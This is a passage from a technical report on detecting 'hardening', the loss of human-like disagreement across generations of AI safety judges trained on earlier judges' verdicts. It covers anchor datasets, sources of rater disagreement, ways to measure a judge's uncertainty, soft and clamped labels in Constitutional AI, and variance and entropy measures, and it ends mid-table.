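Two public datasets come close to these numbers. PluriHarms has 150 prompts and 100 raters. DICES has conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part of DICES, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity, and later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A second part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in India and the United States. For ethical judgments beyond safety, a developer could use the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which pairs real-life dilemmas with people's verdicts and reasons.

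Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 specific questions about topics such as harm, bias and misinformation. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall rating was unsafe. Under this rule, 33% of ratings were unsafe, 6% unsure and the rest safe. A judge that answers one general question about safety is doing a different task, so its probabilities are not comparable with these shares. The developer should ask the judge the same 16 questions and combine its answers by the same rule.

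The shares also depend on who the raters are. For each of the 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues obtained a label from an in-house safety expert, which five other experts checked. In 30% of conversations the expert label was unsafe and the crowd's majority label was safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. Switching from the crowd to the experts would raise the proportion of unsafe labels by 26 percentage points even if no judge changed. Experts know the policy better, but a broad crowd is closer to the people who use the system. An anchor set can hold both sets of labels, as long as the developer keeps them separate and states which one each result uses.

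### Keeping the set frozen and out of training

Besides the prompts, the developer must freeze the raters' instructions, the individual ratings, and the judge's prompt and output format. Zhang and Yang restored some of a judge's lost spread just by rewording its prompt, so an unrecorded edit to the prompt could hide narrowing or be mistaken for it.

In a recursive loop, an anchor set can leak into training through the judges' own verdicts. If a judge's verdicts on the anchor items enter the general log that supplies the next training set, the next judge will learn them as labels. A judge that has memorised the items will tend to answer them with great confidence, which looks like hardening. The developer needs to keep the items, close paraphrases and all earlier verdicts on them out of the training data. Choosing between training runs by their scores on the set would also compromise it.

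Public datasets are more likely to have appeared in a model's training data. DICES has been available since 2023, so a new model may already have trained on it. AIMS would be a particularly bad choice for testing a guard trained on WildGuardMix, because the two datasets share prompts. The guard would have learned the original labels, and the AIMS annotators changed more than a quarter of them. Private items are safer for tracking a lineage of models, but public ones are still useful for comparing judges from different developers.

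People's views can also change, so it helps to have new raters label a sample of the items from time to time. Storing their labels as a second reference is better than overwriting the old ones, which would break the comparison with earlier judges.

### Why raters disagree

A large spread in human judgments is worth preserving in a judge only if it reflects more than mistakes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes mistakes, unclear policies and differences in values, and offers a way to look for them. Its method fits each annotator's labels with a short list of rules, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject", and then compares the rules across annotators.

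Applied to DICES, the method suggested examples of all three sources:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of what the user had written, although the task was to rate the chatbot's last reply. This was a mistake.
- Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request or correcting the user. The expert labels treated these replies as safe, but the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was enough.
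- In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked warmly about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

The paper presents the disagreement in the third case as a difference in values between groups. But the disagreement also depends on whether changing the subject is an adequate response, so a clearer policy might have removed it. The method can be used to find out who disagrees and about what, but not to establish why they disagree.

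In the same paper, five language models labelled responses from WildGuardMix and from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of items in a BeaverTails subset about drugs and weapons. In WildGuardMix, the models disagreed about a refusal to write the script of an unaired *Game of Thrones* episode. The refusal is labelled "unsafe" in the dataset, which looks like a mistake, perhaps because someone labelled the request instead of the reply. The models also disagreed about hypothetical scenarios, where the policy was unclear. The paper attributes disagreement over a factual answer about sexual positions to different views of sexual content. Since all five annotators were models, that disagreement might reflect only differences in their training.

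### Is less disagreement an improvement?

A critic could argue that a good safety judge should show less disagreement. A policy is meant to give similar cases similar verdicts, and people apply long policies poorly.

Berlin and Swanda provide good evidence for this view. They wrote a "constitution" for each category of harm, with definitions, exceptions and worked examples; the one for harassment ran to more than 300 lines. Three people and three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, used the same documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. On non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous in 301.0 cases per 1,000, compared with 84.2 for the models. The gap was smaller for hate speech (23.0 against 13.5) and harassment (43.4 against 37.9, a difference of about two conversations).

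In a separate test on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with a constitution reduced disagreement between two models by a factor of up to 57. This did not require any judge to learn from another's labels, so low disagreement alone is weak evidence of recursive training.

Many of the human departures from the constitution were mistakes. Annotators often filed a conversation under one category when several applied, or reacted to alarming language without checking the rules. Other cases are harder to classify. For example, three of four annotators did not flag a question about downloading a copyrighted film for free, although the constitution listed piracy as a non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda report 100 similar cases, which could account for much of the gap of about 85 conversations on non-violent crime.

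Whether a lower spread is an improvement depends on why the annotators disagreed. If the label is supposed to record whether the policy covers piracy, those three annotators were wrong, and greater agreement among the models is an improvement. If it is supposed to record whether people consider piracy harmful, the annotators showed a real difference in values, and a unanimous verdict discards that information.

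Even a detailed policy leaves some cases open. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample of the remaining disagreements between models and found that most were truly ambiguous. The models cited different provisions of the same document, and the verdict depended on how suspicious one should be of the user. The study recorded only one verdict per model for each conversation, so we can't tell from its results whether any single model was overconfident on such cases.

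### Sorting the contested items

To separate error from values, a developer can put each contested item through the following steps:

1. Ask each rater two questions: whether the written policy prohibits the content, and whether they personally consider it harmful. In the piracy case, a rater could then answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.
2. Ask the same raters again a few weeks later. If many of them reverse their own answers, the item is producing noise.
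3. Show the relevant passage to raters who misapplied the policy and repeat the first question. If they change their answer, the original was probably a mistake. Repeating the second question would only put pressure on them to conform.
4. If the passage supports more than one reading, rewrite it and collect answers from new raters. If agreement on the policy question rises sharply, the wording was the problem.
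5. If careful raters still divide consistently on the second question, treat the split as a difference in values and keep the item in the contested stratum.

Removing careless raters beforehand helps if the developer identifies them by signs such as answering too quickly or giving the same answer throughout. Removing people for disagreeing with the majority would delete the minority views the set is supposed to preserve. When Step 4 leads to a new policy, the developer should also keep the answers given under the old wording, because rewriting the policy may have settled a question of values.

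*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) recommends measuring human agreement before scoring any judge. In that study, two annotators labelled 90 items about astronomy research and reached a kappa of only 0.17, which left no dependable reference. Low agreement is expected on items that divide people over values, so a minimum kappa would exclude the items the developer needs. A better check is to split the raters randomly into two halves and compare their human shares across items. If the halves rank the items differently, the set needs more raters. If they agree closely, the shares are stable, although raters who were all guessing would also produce a stable share near 0.5. The repeated ratings in Step 2 would reveal this, because raters who were guessing would often change their answers.

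## Reading a judge's uncertainty, not only its verdict

A developer who records only verdicts on the anchor set can miss hardening entirely, so they need a probability for each item. The four common ways to get this probability measure different things.

| Method | What it measures | Cost per item | Possible if the API hides probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How the model divides its next word between the verdicts | One run | No |
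| Repeated sampling | How often each verdict comes up | One full run per sample | Yes |
| Stated confidence | The figure the model writes when asked | One slightly longer run | Yes |
| Varied principles or prompts | How far the verdict depends on the standard or the wording | One or more runs per version | Yes, using sampled or stated answers |

### What each method picks up

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developer reads the probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless" where the verdict should appear and divides each by their sum. Raw values of 0.45 and 0.30 become 0.60 and 0.40. The remaining 0.25 went to other tokens, and a large remainder suggests that the model was unlikely to answer in the requested format.

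Format failures can distort the results. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gave a text the lowest possible score when no valid rating could be found in the judge's output. Under that rule, a later judge that broke the format more often would seem to give more extreme ratings. Counting failed outputs separately is safer.

Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities, but a few samples are as imprecise as a small panel of raters: on a contested item, ten leave a standard error of about 0.15. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less predictable. If a judge answers in a single token and has a probability p of saying "harmful" at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is:

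p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.6, a probability of 0.20 becomes 0.09 and the within-item spread roughly halves. At zero, the judge always gives its more likely verdict. Developers of different models recommend different temperatures, so following their advice could make one judge appear to have hardened relative to another with the same underlying probabilities.

Stated confidence is easy to obtain, but it tends to be too high. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found that the confidence models express in words is less reliable and more prone to overconfidence than their token probabilities. It also describes an experiment in which stated scores were almost always near the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. The form of the question may matter too. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a model asked for a single number can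 focus on the answer it already favours. If the model must instead give several answers probabilities that add up to 1, the favoured answer has to share that total with the others.

Varying the principle shows whether a judge's uncertainty comes from the choice of standard. For example, when the request is to work out where a stranger lives from a holiday photo, one judge might give "harmful" a probability of 0.95 under a principle about privacy and 0.05 under one about violence, which averages 0.50. Another judge might give 0.50 under both. The averages are the same, but only the first judge gives a firm verdict under each principle. Rewording a single principle without changing its meaning instead tests how much the verdict depends on phrasing.

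### Asking about people instead of the text

A developer can also ask a model what share of people would call a text harmful. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with sampling ten answers, using posts labelled for hate speech or emotion and pairs of chatbot responses. The study made 120 matched comparisons with models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. On items that strongly divided the annotators, the stated share was closer to the human share in 98% of the comparisons. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

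The test was somewhat biased against sampling, because Ni and colleagues asked the sampled models for the most likely human label. A model that correctly predicted a 60–40 split among people should give the majority answer every time, so its samples would show no spread. Sampling a judge's own verdicts might work better.

Even the models' stated shares were inaccurate on divisive hate-speech posts. They were off from the human share by 0.21 to 0.23 on average, depending on how the models reasoned. The researchers had chosen posts on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, so always guessing 0.50 would have been off by at most 0.17. The models had no information about how the posts were chosen, but the result is still a reason not to use their estimates in place of human ratings.

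A judge's stated share can also differ from the verdicts it gives. It might correctly estimate that 40% of people consider a prompt harmful and still give the verdict "harmless" every time. The next judge trains on those verdicts, so a developer auditing for recursive training needs to measure their distribution directly. The stated share can then show whether a judge that has stopped giving a minority verdict can still predict that some people will give it.

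### When the API hides probabilities

Companies often sell access to a model through an API, an interface that may return only text. The developer can then estimate uncertainty by combining sampling with stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using three open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They asked each model the same question several times and averaged two numbers: the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and the mean confidence stated in those runs.

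They scored each method by how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On humanities questions, a single stated confidence scored 68.5%. Combining stated confidence with agreement between answers raised this to 74.9% with two runs, better than eight runs of stated confidence alone (72.6%) or agreement alone (71.3%). Law was the hardest subject, at 57.4% with a single stated confidence and 68.1% with the combination from eight runs.

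Two runs may be enough to rank answers by how likely they are to be right, but they are far too few to estimate a probability on a contested item. The share of "harmful" verdicts in two runs can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The combined score is also not the probability of a verdict. Suppose three runs out of five return "harmful", two return "harmless", and each states 90% confidence. The combined score is 0.75, because it leaves out the confidence of the two minority runs. Converting each run into a probability of "harmful" and averaging them gives (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1)/5 = 0.58, which is much closer to the 0.6 share of runs that returned "harmful".

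Sampling takes a lot of compute for reasoning models because each sample needs a new chain of reasoning. One hundred samples on each of 400 contested and rare items would take 40,000 runs. If the developer needs only the average spread across the set, ten samples per item would be enough. After the correction for small samples, the average would have a standard error of about 0.002, although the estimate for any single item would still be rough.

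### Soft, hard and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

The choice between these readings affects training as well as auditing. Constitutional AI, published by Anthropic in 2022, is an early and well-documented example. Bai and colleagues needed harmlessness labels for 182,831 pairs of answers and took all of them from a model. They produced each label as follows:

1. They drew one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks which answer is less harmful and more like what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.
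2. They showed a language model the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B).
3. They read the probabilities of the two options and rescaled them to add up to 1.
4. They used the resulting pair, such as 0.60 and 0.40, as a soft label for training a preference model.

Drawing principles at random made the preference model noticeably more robust than using one principle throughout. But each pair received a label under only one principle, so the data don't show which labels would have changed under a different one. A developer would have to run every principle on every item in an anchor set to measure that.

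Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones, and suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. They checked calibration against comparisons for which they had written the better and worse answers themselves, so the check is weak evidence of calibration on pairs that people disagree about.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering, known as chain-of-thought prompting, made the larger models significantly more accurate on the same comparisons. However, the models usually named the better option in their reasoning before giving their answer, so their probabilities were close to 0 or 1. An assistant trained with these probabilities as labels learned to give more extreme responses.

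The researchers dealt with this by clamping, which moves any probability outside a chosen range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% slightly improved the quality of the assistant's responses and 40% to 60% improved it further, so they adopted the narrower range. They gave no measurements of either improvement.

Clamping works because it limits how strongly any one label can affect the preference model. In the usual design, the model's probability that one answer is better depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. A target of 0.98 requires a difference of 3.9, while a target of 0.60 requires only 0.4, so a mistaken label does much less damage after clamping.

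But clamping cannot show which cases are contested. Suppose one pair of answers would divide people 55–45 and another 99–1, and reasoning pushes the probability to 0.98 for both. Clamping then gives both pairs the same label, 0.60, which happens to be close to right for the contested pair but is far too uncertain for the clear one.

Clamped labels would also mislead an auditor. If every probability starts outside the range, every label becomes 0.40 or 0.60, and p(1 − p) is 0.24 for all of them. A lineage's probabilities could move toward 0 and 1 for generations while p(1 − p) for its stored labels stayed near its maximum of 0.25. The developer should therefore save the probabilities before clamping them.

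Averaging over several chains of reasoning would preserve more information. Bai and colleagues noted that they could not get soft labels from a reasoning model without sampling more than one chain per label. When they tested models' accuracy, they did average the probabilities from five chains, which improved accuracy slightly further.

### How reasoning narrows the distribution

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this effect on judges of chatbot answers. They asked GPT-4o and three smaller open models to rate or compare answers, either immediately or after writing a short explanation. The answers came from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations.

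They reported the spread for GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows the average standard deviation of the judge's probabilities on RewardBench, with every scale converted to 0–1.

| Judge and task | Answering immediately | After an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating one answer from 1 to 9 | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, choosing between two answers | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating one answer from 1 to 9 | 0.101 | 0.060 |
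| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing between two answers | 0.318 | 0.215 |

Explanations reduced the spread in all 12 comparisons that Wang and colleagues reported. For GPT-4o's ratings, the standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. This involved no training, so a developer who switched on reasoning between generations would see apparent hardening in the same model.

The loss of spread did not reliably make the judges more accurate. When the mean of the distribution was the score, judges that answered immediately did better in 30 of 40 scoring comparisons. On the safety items, rated one at a time, Llama's accuracy was 80.8% without an explanation and 73.0% with one, while GPT-4o's was nearly the same either way (89.7% and 90.3%). Smaller models often needed the explanation when choosing directly between two answers.

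These figures come from a single explanation per item, and that may exaggerate how much uncertainty disappears. Write q for the probability of "harmful" after one particular chain of reasoning, and p for the average of q over all the chains the judge might write. The full spread then has two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

Suppose that 40% of chains end with q at 0.99 and 60% with q at 0.01. The full spread is 0.24, but the spread from any single chain is only 0.01. Almost all of the uncertainty is about which chain the judge will write. Wang and colleagues did not test averaging over many chains, so we can't tell from their results how much of the lost spread it would recover.

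A wider distribution is not necessarily a better guide to human disagreement. Having the judges answer without explaining first widened their distributions a great deal but barely changed how well they identified the items that divided people. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes, the spread of GPT-4o's ratings had a rank correlation with the spread of the votes of 0.24 when it answered immediately and 0.21 when it explained first. For Llama, the figures were 0.14 and 0.21.

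Reasoning can even help when a model is asked to predict other people's judgments. Ni and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting improved ordinary chat models' estimates of the human share on contested items in 70% of comparisons. Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers beat their chat counterparts in only 18%. In a sample of outputs where the two kinds of model differed, the researchers found that the reasoning models mostly assumed everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way. Training on problems with one right answer may therefore harm these estimates more than reasoning itself does.

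### Skewed examples can move a judge one way only

Many prompts include a few worked examples with verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the balance of those verdicts affects a judge. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They kept the same 200 answers from each of two datasets and changed only the four examples in the prompt.

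| "Yes" verdicts among the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three "yes" examples raised acceptance to 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points above the human consensus, but three "no" examples did not lower acceptance. On NExT-QA, the three "yes" examples led to 66 wrong acceptances and seven wrong rejections.

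Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so "yes" examples tipped many borderline cases, while "no" examples first had to overcome the lean. They didn't record the probabilities behind the verdicts, so they couldn't check this. If they are right, the "no" examples may have lowered the judge's probability of "yes" without changing its verdicts. If that probability fell from 0.75 to 0.55, for instance, the verdict would still be "yes".

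The evidence is narrow because the study used one judge and one skewed set in each direction, and the set with three "yes" examples also contained a different mix of question types. In a harmlessness judge, "yes" might mean "harmful" or "acceptable", so the direction of any bias would have to be tested separately. Still, a developer who takes new examples from the latest judge's output could change the balance of "yes" and "no" examples without noticing, and then mistake the effect for a change in the model.

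### Settings to hold fixed across generations

Other details of the prompt matter too. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the design of judges built on ten reasoning models. When the judges rated sentences for toxicity or sentiment, changing the numerical scale alone shifted the average rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range. When they marked answers to difficult exam questions, their accuracy averaged 96.5% and rarely depended on the design. But detailed prompts cut the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points.

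A developer comparing generations should keep at least these settings the same:

| Setting | What to fix | Why a change would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, the principles and the rating scale | Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that it can shift ratings and the direction of errors |
| Examples | The same examples in the same order, with balanced verdicts | A skewed set can move verdicts by 20 to 30 points |
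| Order of options | Every order, averaged | Judges may favour an answer because of its position |
| Reasoning mode | Whether the judge reasons first, how much, and how many chains the developer averages | One chain can hide most of the spread |
| Temperature | One value for every judge | A lower value looks like hardening |
| Number of samples | The same number per item | Going from 5 to 20 samples raises the average measured spread by 19%, enough to hide a real fall of 16% |

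The order of options matters most when a judge compares two answers. Wang and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. In one test that allowed ties, Llama 3.1 8B was 56.7% accurate when they combined the verdicts from the two orders, and 73.1% accurate when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. The verdicts from the two orders often contradicted each other, but the strength of each preference still carried information that was lost when they combined only the verdicts.

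Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing reasoning effort from medium to low affected neither accuracy nor the balance of errors on the exam answers, which is somewhat reassuring. But they compared verdicts on questions with known answers, so the spread on contested items could still have changed.

Sometimes a setting has to change, for example when a new judge always reasons before answering and the old one did not. The developer can then run the old judge on the anchor set twice, once with its original prompt and once with a prompt that asks for reasoning first. The difference between the runs gives a rough estimate of how much the new setting alone, without retraining, changes the results.

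## Measuring the spread of judgments

Once every judge has scored the anchor set under the same settings, the developer has either a probability or a set of repeated answers for each judge on each item. Four measures summarise how spread out these results are. Each can be calculated within items or between items, and confusing the two can completely hide hardening.

### Four measures on the ten-item example

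Suppose a judge calls item i harmful with probability pᵢ. The within-item version of each measure starts with a single item and then averages over all the items:

- Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If "harmful" counts as 1 and "harmless" as 0, it is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
- Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. If the possible verdicts have probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ qₖ log₂ qₖ, in units called bits. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides evenly between two verdicts has an entropy of 1 bit.
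- The share of ties is the chance that two runs on the same item give the same verdict, which is pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)².
- The share on the commonest score is the larger of pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ.

The between-item variance is the variance of the pᵢ. The between-item entropy is the entropy of all the answers pooled together, minus the average within-item entropy. For the other two between-item measures, each item counts once, with the judge's more likely verdict. The share of ties is the fraction of pairs of items with matching verdicts, and the share on the most common score is the fraction of items with the more common verdict.

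The table applies the measures to the invented ten-item example from the start of the report. "First" is the first judge and "later" is the judge three generations on.

| Measure | Within items, first | Within items, later | Between items, first | Between items, later | All answers pooled, both judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.124 | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.217 | 0.25 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1 |
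| Share of ties | 75% | 93% | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| Share on the commonest score | 81% | 96% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All four within-item measures detect the hardening, but none of the pooled figures do. Between items, variance and entropy rise, while the other two measures stay the same because the more likely verdict on each item did not change.

With two verdicts, the within-item share of ties is always 1 minus twice the variance, so reporting both adds no information. None of the within-item measures can detect a reversal, because a judge that moves from 0.40 to 0.60 on an item keeps the same spread. The developer therefore also needs to compare the judge's probabilities with the human shares.

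Percentage changes in variance can be misleading about which items lost the most variance. On the six clear items, within-item variance falls from 0.048 to 0.010, a drop of 79%. On the four contested items, it falls from 0.238 to 0.069, a drop of 71%. The clear items had the larger percentage drop, but the contested items account for three quarters of the total fall. Reporting the absolute change for each group avoids this problem.

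### Why pooled figures cannot show hardening

The pooled variance of 0.25 in the table is not a coincidence of the invented numbers. Let m be the share of all answers that are "harmful". Each answer is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the average of the squares is also m. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

pooled variance = m − m² = m(1 − m)

The pooled variance therefore depends only on the mean. It also splits exactly into the two kinds of spread:

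average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = m − average of pᵢ²

variance of the pᵢ = average of pᵢ² − m²

Adding the two lines gives m − m² again, so if the mean stays the same, any fall in variance within items must come with an equal rise between them. Pooled variance is 0.25 both for a judge that flips a coin on every item, where all the variance is within items, and for one that always answers "harmful" on half the items and "harmless" on the rest, where all of it is between items. Pooled entropy also depends only on the mean, because with two verdicts m determines both probabilities.

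Changing a model's temperature can shift spread between two sources, repeated answers to the same question and differences between questions, without any retraining. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Variation between repeated answers was larger at a temperature of 0.8, and variation between questions was larger at 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures. CRUXEval answers are scored as right or wrong, and the same arithmetic applies to judgments of harmful or harmless.

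Pooling scores across prompts also inflates measures of agreement. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers. Adding some deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

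### Ratings with more than two points

The identity holds only when there are two possible verdicts. On a scale from 1 to 10, a judge could replace its 3s and 9s with 5s and 7s, leaving its mean at 6 but reducing its pooled variance from 9 to 1. Pooled figures can therefore show that ratings have narrowed, but not whether the judge has become more consistent on each item or has started to treat different items alike.

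Entropy and variance are not interchangeable on a five-point scale. A judge that rates half of its cases 1 and half 5 has an entropy of 1 bit, as does one that rates half 3 and half 4, but their variances are 4 and 0.25. Because entropy ignores the distance between ratings, it may not change when ratings move toward the middle of the scale. Variance may barely change when a judge stops using a rare rating, so the tail needs separate tests.

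If the developer saves only one rating per item, they can miss even a large change in within-item spread. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two score distributions with different entropies can produce the same single score. For example, a judge that always rates an answer 3 and one that rates it 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 both have 3 as their most likely rating.

Ties are more informative on a rating scale than when there are only two possible verdicts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 outputs, eight versions each of 39 tables, three times each. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the outputs, but the rest varied enough that the same version or versions scored highest in all three runs for only 16 tables.

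Ties can also come from the scoring format. Landesberg's judge could use any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16.1% in the reference ratings. When Landesberg asked the same model to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on a matched set of pairs. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference ratings favored one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. The model could often tell apart answers it had scored the same. A developer who finds more ties in a later judge can use the same check to see whether the judge can no longer tell the answers apart or has only stopped giving them different scores.

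The most common score is often the highest one available. *GRRM* (2026), a study of judges for machine translation, calls the fraction of answers with the maximum score the saturation rate. A judge with a high saturation rate can still be accurate. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly constant rewards within each of eight sampled groups of four answers. A smaller judge's rewards varied more, and training against it produced the better assistant. Eight groups are a small sample, but the result is a reason not to choose each new judge by accuracy alone.

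AI judges' scores can also span a narrower range than people's from the start. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 AI judges with human scores on essays from ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam marked from 0 to 1,000. The judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth, bringing the two groups 278 points closer together. Part of this narrowing is probably due to chance, because some essays with extreme human scores got lucky or unlucky marks, and a second human marker would also tend to score them nearer the middle. The comparison did not involve successive generations of models, so the narrowing is not evidence of recursive training.

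Changing the scoring instructions can also alter spread. *EvoRS* (2026) compared general criteria for a whole task with criteria written for each query. The mean score barely changed, from 0.687 to 0.678, but the standard deviation among answers to the same query rose by 42%. The overall standard deviation rose by only 21%, so it understated the change in spread within queries.

### Correcting for a small number of answers

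Within-item variance estimated from a few runs is too low on average. Multiplying it by n/(n − 1) corrects this, as it does for small panels of human raters, except that n is now the number of runs per item.

Between-item variance is overestimated, because chance differences in the runs make items look more different than they are. The excess is about 1/n of the true within-item variance. With five runs per item on a large set of items like the ten in the example, the first judge's variance would average 0.099 within items and 0.151 between them, instead of 0.124 and 0.126. To remove the excess, the developer can divide the corrected within-item variance by n and subtract the result from the between-item variance.

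Entropy is harder to correct. The usual estimate, called the plug-in estimate, applies the entropy formula to the observed shares. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) includes a proof that this estimate is too low on average. The entropy curve bends downwards, so chance errors above and below the true share lower the estimate more than they raise it. A standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2n), where K is the number of possible verdicts. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

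For two verdicts and five runs, the correction adds 0.14 bits. On an item where the judge divides evenly, the plug-in estimate averages 0.83 bits, and the correction raises it to 0.98, close to the true value of 1. On an item where one verdict has a probability of 0.01, the true entropy is 0.08 bits, but the corrected estimate averages 0.18. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) instead sets K to the number of different answers observed, so the correction adds nothing when all five runs agree. The estimate for the 0.01 item then averages about 0.04 bits, which is too low. Neither version works well on items where the judge is nearly certain, and hardening makes such items increasingly common.

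These errors can change a study's conclusions. Arora and colleagues repeated earlier work on the link between nouns' grammatical gender and the adjectives used with them, and found that the measured effect nearly halved with a better estimator. That effect was a difference between two entropies, like the between-item entropy in the table. With few runs per item, variance is the safer measure because its correction is right on average, whatever the probability. Entropy is more useful when the developer can read token probabilities instead of sampling.

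A developer who runs the whole anchor set five times can estimate the mean within-item variance more precisely by calculating it item by item than by inferring it from the variance of the overall average. The second method works in principle because the variance of the overall average equals the mean within-item variance divided by the number of items. But five averages are a very small sample, and using only them discards most of the information in the runs. In a simulation with 100 evenly divided items and five runs, Wang found that the variance of the estimate based on overall averages was about 500 times that of the item-by-item estimate.

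### Bootstrapping over items

A fall in spread might depend on which items the developer happened to include. The *bootstrap* estimates this uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Calculate the within-item variance for both judges on every item, and take the difference for each item.
2. Draw items at random from the anchor set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all.
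3. Average the differences in the new set.
4. Repeat Steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is a 95% confidence interval for the change.

The developer must resample whole items, not individual runs, because 100 runs on one prompt give little information about how the judge treats other prompts. Landesberg likewise resampled whole prompts 1,000 times, keeping the four answers to each prompt together. If the anchor set has strata, the developer should resample within each one to preserve the mix of clear and contested items.

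Taking the difference between two judges on each item narrows the interval. In the ten-item example, within-item variance falls by 0.090, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.13. If the judges had scored separate sets of ten similar items, the interval would have been about 0.03 to 0.15. Wang calculated a larger benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. On that set, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to reach the usual 5% significance level in an unpaired test. Pairing the results by problem and averaging repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

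Resampling items measures only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. Training the same judge again with a different random seed could also change the spread, and measuring that variation would require training several judges on the same data.

### The peer-review experiment

The design of the peer-review experiment by Ho and colleagues is the closest available template for an experiment on harmlessness judges, although their experiment did not concern ethics or harm.

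The researchers began by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on official reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, for the years 2018 to 2023. The resulting model then reviewed papers from the 2024 conference. The researchers trained four successors from this model, using mixtures in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the 2024 reviews were generated. All four had the same number of training reviews, filtering and training settings, so they were meant to differ only in the source of the reviews.

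Each successor then reviewed the same 2,000 papers three times each. Ho and colleagues had kept these papers out of all training. To compare the reviews by meaning, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They measured the spread within papers as the average distance between a paper's three embeddings, and the spread between papers as the average squared distance from the centre of all the embeddings. They also calculated the entropy of the ratings, pooled over all papers.

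| Generated share of training reviews | Rating entropy (bits) | Distance between reviews of the same paper | Spread across papers |
|---|---|---|---|
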